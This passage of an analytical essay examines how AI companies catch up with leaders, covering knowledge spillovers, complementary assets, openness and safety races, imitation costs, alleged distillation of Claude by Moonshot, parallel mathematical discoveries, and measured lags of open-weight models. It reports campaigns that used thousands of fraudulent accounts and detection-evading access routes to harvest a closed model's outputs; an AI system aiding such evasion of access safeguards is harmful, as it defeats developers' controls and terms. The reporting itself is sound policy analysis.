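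*Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* quotes Seb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, as saying that "people overrate individual intelligence" and that most innovations come from cooperation and competition. The essay treats this view as a typical mistake of economists writing about AI. Its title suggests the reason, that the parts of one mind can work together without a market. A company that runs many thousands of copies of its model could have something like Hanson's large community of tool builders in its data centres. Progress could then consist entirely of small insights, and one company could still own most of them.

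In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) raise a similar possibility for the economy in general. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning can't work because the knowledge it needs is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that powerful AI could write down know-how that used to exist only in people's heads and could process far more information, which would change who is best placed to make decisions. This could help or hurt an AI developer, because a written record of how its best engineers work is easier to use across the company than their memories, but also much easier to steal.

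### When ideas leak and the leaders win anyway

Yudkowsky noted in a comment that several competitors can use the same good design at once, whereas an AI that took over a lot of computing power could defend it against the others. This is the difference between nonrival and rival goods, and it leads to a second route to concentration that doesn't require any AI to improve itself.

*Old Moats for New Models*, a 2024 paper by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, starts from David Teece's 1986 theory of why inventors often lose out to other firms. Teece thought the outcome depended on how well the inventor could control the knowledge and on who held the complementary assets. These are the other things a firm needs to turn an idea into something people will buy, such as factories, sales networks or a trusted brand. When an idea is easy to copy, the money goes to whoever has assets that rivals can't get.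 For example, the formulation patents on synthetic insulin ran out over twenty years ago, but Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market.

Azoulay and colleagues name six complementary assets in AI. The most obvious are the compute to train models, the capacity to serve them to customers, and non-public training data. The fourth is feedback from a large user base, which may improve a developer's model and attract more users, though Azoulay and colleagues say it is too early to be sure. The last two are safety systems and the tests used to compare models. The tests seem the weakest asset, because many are public. Owners of web browsers and messaging apps have a further advantage, since they can offer their own model to people who didn't seek it out.

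A free idea can widen the gap between a large company and a small one. In a hypothetical example, a published method cuts the cost of answering a query by 20%, but adapting it to a company's own systems costs $20 million in engineering. A company that answers 100 billion queries a year at one cent each saves $200 million a year. A start-up that answers one billion at the same cost would save only $2 million a year, so the method isn't worth adopting.

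Azoulay and colleagues studied the leak of Meta's first Llama model. In early 2023 Meta offered the model's weights to researchers who applied for them, and about a week later somebody posted them on the internet forum 4chan. Universities and start-ups produced several adapted versions within a month. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or two of its direct descendants. A Google employee wrote in a leaked internal memo that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat" to keep competitors out. But customers kept adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak made research on language models much easier without obvious damage to the market leaders.

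The paper leaves some doubt about how well developers can keep their ideas. It finds that pioneers have strong protection for now, because they can hide their weights and much of training is a craft learned by doing. It predicts that this protection will weaken as engineers change jobs. Its main forecast is that a few firms will control the leading models and newcomers will mostly build applications on top of them, as app developers do with smartphones.

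But a newcomer can rent compute, and Amazon rents it even to developers whose models compete with its own. Complementary assets such as compute keep newcomers out only if the owners refuse to share them or if renting them costs more than investors will pay. Azoulay and colleagues want governments to make sharing easier, for instance by negotiating for compute on behalf of many universities at once. They also concede that the future leaders might be companies that didn't exist when they wrote. The industry would then still be concentrated, but under different companies.

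They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to hurt its rivals. Meta was the candidate in 2024, but they doubted it would keep doing so if openness began to conflict with its other goals. Even if it did, they expected limited effects, as with Android. Google gave Android away, and many companies made Android phones, but hardly anyone started a competing operating system.

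### Openness and the race

Bostrom focused more on how openness would affect the world in the long run than on who would profit from it. He defined openness as releasing code and publishing scientific results as promptly as possible. He thought this was mostly good in the short run, since code and algorithms are nonrival and more people could use them. He expected the effect to be small because AI companies already published much of their work in 2016, when he first circulated the analysis.

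For the longer term, Bostrom distinguished a rule that makes every developer share from one developer's decision to share. A rule might reduce what all developers can earn, and so reduce research. A single developer that publishes more than it has to doesn't weaken anyone else's right to keep secrets, so its decision will more often speed up progress, especially if it publishes basic research or better methods. He also mentioned a model by the economist Gilles Saint-Paul in which even voluntary sharing can slow progress, because the free work drives out too much commercial research. People who argue over openness often overlook the difference between required and voluntary sharing. Moonshot's choice to publish and a law requiring OpenAI to publish could have opposite effects on investment.

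Bostrom's main long-run worry was the race to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. If everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the competitors, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader in a close race can take few precautions without being overtaken. Bostrom imagined a developer that needs six more months to design and test controls after finishing the rest of its AI. With a nine-month lead, it can do that work and still finish first, but with a three-month lead, a rival that skips the work will overtake it. The same problem arises when safety measures make an AI slower or less capable.

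More competitors also means a greater chance that at least one is reckless. If each independently has a 10% chance of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one will is 19% with two competitors and 88% with twenty. Likewise, if twenty independent research groups each have a 10% chance of finding a valuable follow-up idea, the chance that at least one finds it is 88%. By increasing the number of groups, openness therefore makes discovery more likely but also makes it less likely that all of them will use safeguards.

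Openness makes it less likely that one developer will keep all the benefits of advanced AI, which Bostrom counted in its favour. But reducing concentration can conflict with safety, because a longer lead gives the leading developer both more time for caution and more power over everyone else. The leader also might not use that time for caution. It could use it to make money or extend its lead.

Safety rules can cause the same conflict. Azoulay and colleagues point out that large developers can meet strict requirements more easily than small ones. They compare this to Europe's privacy law, after which the market for web services became more concentrated. If a government makes AI safer by making models more expensive to release, fewer companies might be able to release them.

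Bostrom also thought that the kind of group sharing would favour depends on what is scarce. If compute is the bottleneck, sharing ideas increases the advantage of existing wealth and power, since rich companies and governments can buy the most chips. If the bottleneck is a missing idea, sharing helps small groups. Suppose a small group has a 20% chance of finding any given idea within some period. A group ten times its size has a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If others have published all but one of the ideas needed, the large group is about four and a half times as likely to find it. If both work in secret and each has to find five ideas by itself, the small group's chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, against 57% for the large one, which makes the large group almost 1,800 times as likely to succeed.

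That last result is a problem for the argument that openness prevents a takeover. If the final idea makes AI drastically more powerful and the chips to run it are already available, publishing the other four raises the chance that a small, unknown group will take control.

He suggested that developers be open about some things and not others. They should share safety methods, be frank about their goals, and let outsiders examine their work, since people easily fool themselves about whether their own system is safe. They could also own shares in one another, as Hanson had suggested in 2008, so that losing the race would cost them less.

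Bostrom considered a plan in which developers publish freely at first and stop when AI becomes dangerous. The early openness would do little to make the race closer, because old ideas would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes hasn't really promised to share. Ilya Sutskever proposed almost the same plan to OpenAI's other founders in January 2016, and OpenAI later became closed.

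### Where the forecasts part

By the end of their 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky had both traced much of their disagreement to how AI progress happens. If it takes thousands of small insights, no ordinary research group will find most of them, and a leader gains only a little by keeping its own secret. If most progress comes from a few large insights, one group could find several in a row and be far ahead before anyone notices. AI-driven research complicates this because it may let one company find thousands of small insights by itself.

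They also disagreed about whether an insight found in one system works in another. The chain of work from Mamba to K3 supports Hanson's view that it does, but the researchers at each step had published their work. An insight that would transfer easily may still not spread if outsiders don't know it exists.

Azoulay and colleagues could accept Hanson's view on both points and still expect concentration, because they think the things needed to use ideas will stay scarce even as ideas become plentiful. If they are right, who owns the data centres matters more than secrecy, and publishing more papers would do little to prevent concentration.

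Each forecast implies something that people can now look for:

| Forecast | What should happen if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| Hanson | Developers settle on similar designs, borrow from one another and stay close together |
| Yudkowsky | Improvements stay inside the project that made them, and gaps widen as AI does more of the research |
| Boldrin and Levine | Developers earn enough from being early to pay for their next model, even though others copy them |
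| Azoulay and colleagues | Few companies make leading models, and start-ups mostly build applications |
| Bostrom | Developers with close rivals take less time over safety than those with a long lead |

Judging most of these requires measurements of leads and spending, but some of the 2008 predictions are easier to judge. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He preferred projects like Cyc, in which people enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models have gone much further with raw text than he expected. But he was partly right about content. He also wrote that an AI would need to inherit large parts of what humans already know, and language models learn mostly from human writing.

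Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to do one demanding human job, such as research in biology, could learn many others. This looks right, since the leading developers sell general models rather than one for each profession. He was less accurate about the barriers between systems, because most language models now share the transformer design or a close variant, and distillation works even between models with different internals. It is still unclear whether he was right to rule out programmers smoothly improving an AI past the level of a very smart person without the AI ever understanding its own workings and rapidly improving itself.

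Moonshot is a difficult case for Azoulay and colleagues because the start-up built a leading model of its own, while their forecast would have had it build applications on another company's model. But their theory would predict the shortage of compute that limited Moonshot's sales of K3.

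## Copying and inventing: how followers catch up

Moonshot built K3 with far less money and computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic had. If it did so mainly by copying them, it should stay a step behind and would stall if they stopped investing. If it worked out the important ideas itself or learned them from open research, it could one day lead. The American government and some well-informed observers disagree about which happened. It is hard to tell partly because copying and inventing take many of the same skills.

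### The price of a copy

In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of what it costs to imitate a new product legally. They collected data on 48 products from firms in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and counted every expense from research to the factory and the marketing launch. On average, an imitator spent about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long (Mansfield 1984, in *R&D and Innovation*). Patents usually made little difference. They raised the cost of imitation by less than 20% for 23 of 33 patented products, and rivals imitated about 60% of the patented products within four years.

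Levin and colleagues asked research managers similar questions in the Yale survey. Of the survey's categories, a major new process without a patent is the closest to a closed developer's training method. In 104 of 127 industries, the typical manager thought duplicating such a process would cost between 51% and 100% as much as the original research. In 84 of 129 industries, the typical manager thought duplicating it would take one to three years.

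If Mansfield's average held for AI, a follower would need about $3.25 billion to match a model that cost $5 billion, and the leader would have little to fear from anyone who couldn't spend that much. But his figure includes costs such as building a factory, which may be as high for the second firm as for the first. Anyone can download K3's weights for almost nothing, and a competent team can learn its attention method from a paper. Mansfield's average is a better guide to the cost of copying unpublished methods, which a follower has to work out for itself.

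Mansfield also found that industries tend to be less concentrated when imitation is cheap, a relationship he thought was surprisingly close. If that holds for AI, the cost of copying will help determine how many companies can stay near the frontier.

### Why imitators need researchers

Cohen and Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989) offered a reason why copying costs so much. Firms do research partly to invent things and partly to be able to learn from competitors and universities. Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and make money from it. This ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. For example, students who had learned the programming language Pascal picked up LISP much more effectively than students who started with LISP.

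Cohen and Levinthal saw little reason to separate the ability to learn from the ability to solve new problems, since both depend on connecting new material to old. They also warned that a firm that neglects a field early may be unable to catch up later, because it can no longer tell which outside developments matter.

Spillovers can encourage research as well as discourage it, because a firm with its own researchers can use more of what its rivals publish. Suppose the ideas rivals publish each year would be worth $100 million to a firm that could use them all. With a research team the firm can get 60% of that value, and without one only 10%. The team is then worth $50 million a year before it has invented anything, and more if the rivals publish more. This only partly answers Ball's worry about investment, because a team that can understand other people's work costs much less than a frontier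 training run.

Aghion and Jaravel, in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, use a formula that shows how far imitation can take a follower. They wrote it for countries, but it works for any group chasing a leader. Let *a* be the follower's level as a fraction of the leader's. The follower grows at the rate

g = μₙ(γ − 1) + μₘ(1/a − 1),

where μₙ is how much it innovates, γ is the factor by which an innovation improves its level, and μₘ is how much it imitates. Take μₙ = 0.1, γ = 1.5 and μₘ = 0.1. A follower at half the leader's level grows by 15% a year, of which 10 points come from imitation. At 90% of the leader's level it grows by about 6%, and imitation supplies only 1 point of that.

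A follower that never innovates eventually stops gaining on the leader. If the leader grows by 10% a year, a pure imitator with an imitation intensity of μₘ = 0.1 settles at half the leader's level. To settle at 90%, it would have to imitate nine times as intensively. So a company close behind the frontier is either doing substantial research of its own or has found an unusually fast way to copy.

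### How ideas reach a rival

The Yale survey asked managers how well different methods work for learning about a competitor's new process. Most of these methods have a counterpart in AI.

| Method | Rating (1–7) | Counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent research | 4.76 | Working out a method after seeing that a rival has one |
| Licensing | 4.58 | Paying for the right to use weights or code |
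| Publications and technical meetings | 4.07 | Papers, conference talks, posted code |
| Taking the product apart | 4.07 | Studying released weights; distilling a model's answers |
| Hiring the rival's researchers | 4.02 | The same |
| Reading patents | 3.88 | The same, though developers keep many methods secret |
| Talking to the rival's employees | 3.64 | The same |

The managers ranked doing the research themselves highest. One manager told Levin and colleagues that learning what a competitor has done can also help a firm's own projects in other areas. Taking the product apart scored higher for learning about new products, at 4.83.

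Followers learn different things from each route. A paper explains a method but may leave out the failed attempts. Released weights come with the layout of the network, because nobody could run the model without it. A researcher who changes jobs can also bring knowledge of the failed attempts and judgement about what to try next. In a third of the industries in the survey, hiring and conversation mattered most for learning about processes, and hiring scored 5.1 in those industries.

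Followers also learn from seeing that something works. Suppose a new training method would be worth $200 million and searching for it would cost $60 million. If a company thinks it has only a 20% chance of finding one, the search is worth $40 million on average, so it won't start. When a rival announces a model that clearly uses such a method, the company might raise its estimate to 80%. The search is then worth $160 million on average, even though the rival has revealed nothing about how the method works.

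Something like this may have happened with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024 and hid the steps from users. DeepSeek released its own, R1, four months later, and Interconnects credits it with building one faster than many American companies. But according to Just Security, OpenAI later told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. An outsider can't easily tell how much DeepSeek owed to its own research, to OpenAI's example and to those outputs.

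### What a student model learns

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. In the textbook form of distillation, a "student" model reads the same text as a "teacher" and adjusts its weights until its probabilities are close to the teacher's. If the teacher gives token i the probability tᵢ and the student gives it sᵢ, training tries to reduce

−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ,

which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Take a sentence that begins "The capital of Australia is". A teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 8%. The student learns the answer, and it also learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake while Tuesday isn't.

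Customers of a closed model often see only the text it writes. A follower can still send it many questions, collect the answers and train a new model to write similar ones. Text alone gives the follower less information per token, but the follower can also ask the closed model to write out its reasoning, make up practice problems or mark the new model's work.

The answers don't contain the teacher's weights, its code or the design of its network. A follower also needs a capable model of its own to train. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed how much that model matters. The researchers trained open models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. At first the results looked excellent. Crowd workers who didn't know which model wrote each answer rated about 70% of the best imitator's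 answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

But tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving showed no improvement over the original open models, and some scores fell as the researchers added more data. The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, the best of them gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but the content was completely wrong. The crowd workers mostly lacked the expertise to notice such errors.

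Narrow copying worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one kind of factual question, its accuracy on such questions came close to ChatGPT's. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. They concluded that open developers should build better base models instead of imitating proprietary ones.

Later research has found that a model learns more from another model's worked reasoning than from its short answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small open model with 3 billion weights on reasoning from three commercial models. It then tested the small model on two sets of maths problems, the school-level word problems in GSM8K and the harder problems in MATH.

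| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The gain on the easier problems is very large, but the untrained model's score of below 1% suggests that it was partly failing to answer in the expected form. Training on the reasoning may have taught it to use arithmetic it already knew. On the harder problems, the student scored only one to five points higher with reasoning than with final answers alone.

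A teacher model can also be too advanced for its student. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models struggle to learn from the reasoning of much stronger ones. It proposes giving the student the first part of a correct solution and counting how often it can finish the problem. If it rarely can, that solution is probably poor teaching material for it. Cohen and Levinthal made a similar argument about firms, which need related knowledge of their own to make use of knowledge from outside.

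The difference between style and accuracy hasn't gone away either. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) trained very small models, with under a billion weights, to summarise articles. Students of a reasoning model wrote better summaries than students of an ordinary model of the same size, but their summaries were no more faithful to the source. On 22 short articles, 55% of their summaries were faithful, against 74% for the ordinary model's students.

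These experiments used small student models, so they provide little evidence about a company like Moonshot, whose base model is among the largest in the world. Such a company wants help with the last stage of training, not with general knowledge. In that stage, a model improves by trial and error on tasks that somebody has to invent and grade. Thompson argues that distillation has become more valuable as this stage has grown in importance, because Chinese companies can use American models as teachers instead of building all the tasks from scratch.

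### Did Moonshot copy Claude?

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed public count of such copying. Anthropic said three companies in China, where it doesn't sell Claude, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Moonshot's requests focused on coding, data analysis, images and the use of software tools, and it later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic said it had matched data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

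Anthropic did not say how much text Moonshot collected, but if each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 6.8 billion. That is less than 0.05% of the 15 trillion tokens used to train the Swiss model Apertus, but 45 times the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues tried. At $30 per million tokens, the price Thompson gives for the output of OpenAI's Sol model, the text would have cost about $200,000. Even if the exchanges were ten times as long, it would have cost around $2 million. This is little compared with what Mansfield's imitators spent, though the follower still has to pay for a model that can learn from the text.

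K3 came out five months after Anthropic's post, and the American government made a separate accusation about it. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. Kratsios said Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to Stout, he also said Moonshot had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand.

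In China's first direct reply, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Commerce called the accusations baseless and pointed to the very short interval between the American and Chinese releases. Nusca (2026), in *White House accuses Moonshot K3 of distilling Anthropic Fable*, notes that Anthropic had released Fable only the month before K3. Moonshot must have begun training a model of K3's size well before then, so Fable can hardly have shaped more than the final stage of training. But a teacher model helps most in that stage, and companies can act quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

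On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency claimed much more broadly in an advisory that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reports. The advisory named six companies, including Moonshot. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory also listed the American models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the activity, according to Associated Press (2026).

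Nathan Lambert disagrees about how much distillation mattered, writing in Interconnects that it contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree". K3 came third on one broad index of model quality and first in a ranking of models that write web pages, and he thinks such results come from solving the same problems as OpenAI and Anthropic. High scores alone don't prove this because, as Lambert notes, a student model can outperform its teacher. K3's design, which Moonshot published, is better evidence because a company can't extract a new attention method from another model's answers.

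Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. Reuters adds that this could make American limits on chip sales to China less effective, because Chinese developers can draw on the abilities of American models.

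Lambert's view and the American agencies' view conflict less than they seem to. Suppose the leading model scores 90 on some test, and a follower reaches 80 through its own work, then gains 6 points from distillation. Those 6 points are only 7% of the follower's final score of 86, but they close 60% of its gap with the leader. In an article that Thompson quotes, Dean Meyer and Konstantine Buhler similarly argue that distillation shortens the expensive last stretch between a strong base model and the frontier.

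The accusers also say that copying does not make a follower equal. Kratsios wrote in April that distilled models do not reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Amodei said in his July post for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. In Aghion and Jaravel's formula, a follower that only imitates also stays behind.

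Everyone in this argument has an interest in it. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and wrote that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are. Lambert builds open models, admired Moonshot's team when he visited, and runs a newsletter that signed the industry letter. There is fairly strong evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that this explains K3. The best test would be to retrain K3 without the distilled data, which only Moonshot could do.

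### Whether distillation is theft

If a rival distills Claude, Anthropic still has the model but loses some of its ability to exclude others from Claude's capabilities, and with it some future income. Whether that is theft depends on what customers are entitled to do with the answers they pay for.

Taking a product apart to copy it is an old and normally lawful way to compete. American trade-secret law generally allows it if the copier obtained the product honestly. Anthropic objects to competitors who use false accounts and break its terms of service to distil its models, but not to distillation as such, which it says developers routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Amodei wants government measures to deter industrial-scale distillation, mainly because he fears it will help China overtake the United States. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned in July that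 distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft" could bring sanctions.

The industry letter published by Microsoft calls distillation a widely used technique and part of a long tradition of improving on earlier technology. It also calls "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" a legitimate concern and recommends targeted legal and commercial rules to address them. Amodei quoted that recommendation with approval, so the two sides nearly agree about distillation through false accounts. They leave open the harder case of a company that signs up under its own name, pays full price and trains a rival model on the outputs. Only the developer's terms of service forbid that, and the letter doesn't say whether such terms should be binding.

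Stout would give developers more of the responsibility for stopping large-scale copying. A company that sells access can see payments, accounts and patterns of questions long before a regulator can, so it is in the best position to stop it. He worries that if the government restricts open models instead, developers will have less reason to improve their own security. Anthropic has added detection systems, but it describes networks of resellers that replace each banned account with a new one, including one that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. These networks mix copying with ordinary customers' requests, so stricter blocking would also block people who have done nothing wrong.

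Thompson goes furthest, questioning whether distillation wrongs the developers, since they built their own models from text on the open internet, mostly without asking the people who wrote it. He wants a law that declares collecting training data fair use and also bars terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies.

His proposal would fix an oddity. American companies that build open models obey the terms of service, so they can't learn directly from Claude or GPT, but they can learn from Chinese models, some of which have allegedly learned from Claude and GPT. Thompson says that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Chinese models to start its own trial-and-error training. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers are also building products on Chinese open models, and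 the Chinese ministry accuses many of these developers of distillation.

The comparison with web text is imperfect because a novelist whose book went into Claude's training data competes with Claude only in part, while a model distilled from Claude is meant to do the same jobs for the same customers. Many writers and illustrators would answer that AI has taken their customers as well. But even if Thompson's position is fair, it may create bad incentives. A developer that had to let paying competitors distil its models could raise its prices, hide more of the models' reasoning, or keep its best model for its own use, as Arrow expected inventors to do when they couldn't protect what they sold. Thompson accepts this risk because he thinks the leading developers can earn enough from efficiency, popular products and high volume.

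### The same discovery twice

Outsiders can't easily see how a company trained its models, so it is hard to show that two companies had the same idea independently. This is easier to show in mathematics, because a theorem is either proved or not, and the companies have published dates along with their proofs.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as the New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The result shows that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, doesn't have to grow exponentially with the puzzle's size. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said that an internal Claude model had found the main algorithm without human help on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. Anthropic therefore can't have learned the method from that release.

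It happened again four weeks later, on 23 November, when first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, are different, a question open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The proofs show that nobody can calculate a quantity called the permanent of a grid of numbers using only a moderate (polynomial) number of additions and multiplications, although a very similar quantity, the determinant, is easy to calculate.

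If a problem has gone unsolved for over forty years, two companies are unlikely to solve it on the same day by coincidence. The most likely explanation is that both had recently built models good enough to solve it and had read the same literature. But the discoveries may have been further apart than the release dates suggest, because once one company publishes, the other has a strong reason to publish what it has been holding back.

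Rumour could also have played a part, as in the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that these equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before, but the company says his prompts could not have influenced its model. Even if OpenAI saw nothing, hearing that a method looked promising could have saved it a lot of searching. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after OpenAI published first, and in November they released a proof for the harder case with no outside force.

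How long a company can keep a discovery to itself depends mostly on how many rivals are capable of making it. If each rival has a 10% chance of finding a given result in any week, a company that hides the result will have it alone for an average of ten weeks with one rival, but only about two and a half with five. The company also risks losing credit for the result, and credit is most of a mathematical proof's value to an AI company.

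A company can keep a training method to itself more easily than a proof. Everybody knows the famous open problems, but outsiders may not know that a particular training method exists. Checking a proof takes little computing power, whereas testing a training method at full scale takes a great deal. OpenAI and Anthropic also have some of the strongest models in the world, and a follower with weaker models might have taken much longer to make the same discoveries. People notice the cases where two companies make matching discoveries, but those cases don't show how many results only one company has.

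Secrecy also leads companies to repeat each other's research. Levin and colleagues noted that firms avoid this duplication when they can easily learn from one another. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours, or about a century of nonstop work for one agent. A rival that had to find the proof itself might need just as much agent time. By contrast, Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers who could read the Exponential Time Hypothesis result posted simpler versions within days.

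## How long a lead lasts

Outsiders can test every released model, so they can measure how long followers take to match a leading model, even if they can't see how the followers did it.

### Measuring the lag

The usual approach compares the scores of open-weight and closed models on the same test. The lag is the time from the first day when a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high as the open-weight model to the day when the open-weight model's weights became public.

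*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the Progress Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's single scale for comparing models from different years. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, scores 337. The first closed model to reach that level was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot posted K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days.

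The lag changes if other dates are used. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that Moonshot was already selling access to the model, which would make the lag 52 days. The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. On 3 December K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, so Raschka put the lag at 93 days. By then Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

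K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 27 July. If no other open model had passed it before K3.1 Pro, the lag would have grown to 194 days by 3 November and dropped to 64 the next day. The average over that period would have been about 145 days. In general, if each new open model is L months behind at release and the next one arrives T months later, the average lag is L + T/2. Averaging over every day therefore gives a longer lag than measuring only on release days.

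### The 2026 estimates

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open model was on average four months behind the best closed model, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch compared the models on its own index, the ECI, which combines many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date when the best closed model wasn't clearly better. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the closed model as clearly better only if the open model came out ahead in fewer than 5% of the recalculations.

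That test is generous. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below GPT-5.2 from December 2025 (153.7). It has therefore caught up with GPT-5, but it counts as matching GPT-5.2 only if a gap of about two points is allowed. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.

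Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's simplified calculation puts open models 4.4 months behind and finds that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the best open one manages about seven-hour tasks. For open models, the doubling time is only 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but Aghion and Jaravel's formula suggests that a follower gains less from imitation as it gets closer to the leader.

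Nathan Lambert judged in Interconnects, just after K3's launch, that the gap had shrunk to three to five months. People had been debating a range of six to nine months.

Two government bodies have tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Zhipu released in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the model similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives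 the second result less weight because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

Zhipu released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch, Barry found that its scores matched those of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

| Source | Date (2026) | Measure | Method | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January–May | General ability (ECI) | Average over every day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
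| CAISI | July | General ability | GLM-5.2 matched to an older closed model | 6 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched to older closed models | 4–7 months |
| Interconnects | July | General ability | Lambert's judgement after K3 | 3–5 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | Trend fitted to METR's data | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 matched to the earlier closed frontier | 6–7 months |
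| Raschka | December | General ability (Progress Index) | K3.1 Pro matched to Fable 5.1 | 3 months |

Open models are sometimes further behind in other areas than in hacking. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

K3 did unusually badly at hacking for such a strong model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, in an assessment by CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart. We can't convert this gap into months without knowing when American models scored 32.2%. Some of the lag in hacking may be deliberate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured that model's ability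 to write working attacks and reduced it before releasing the weights.

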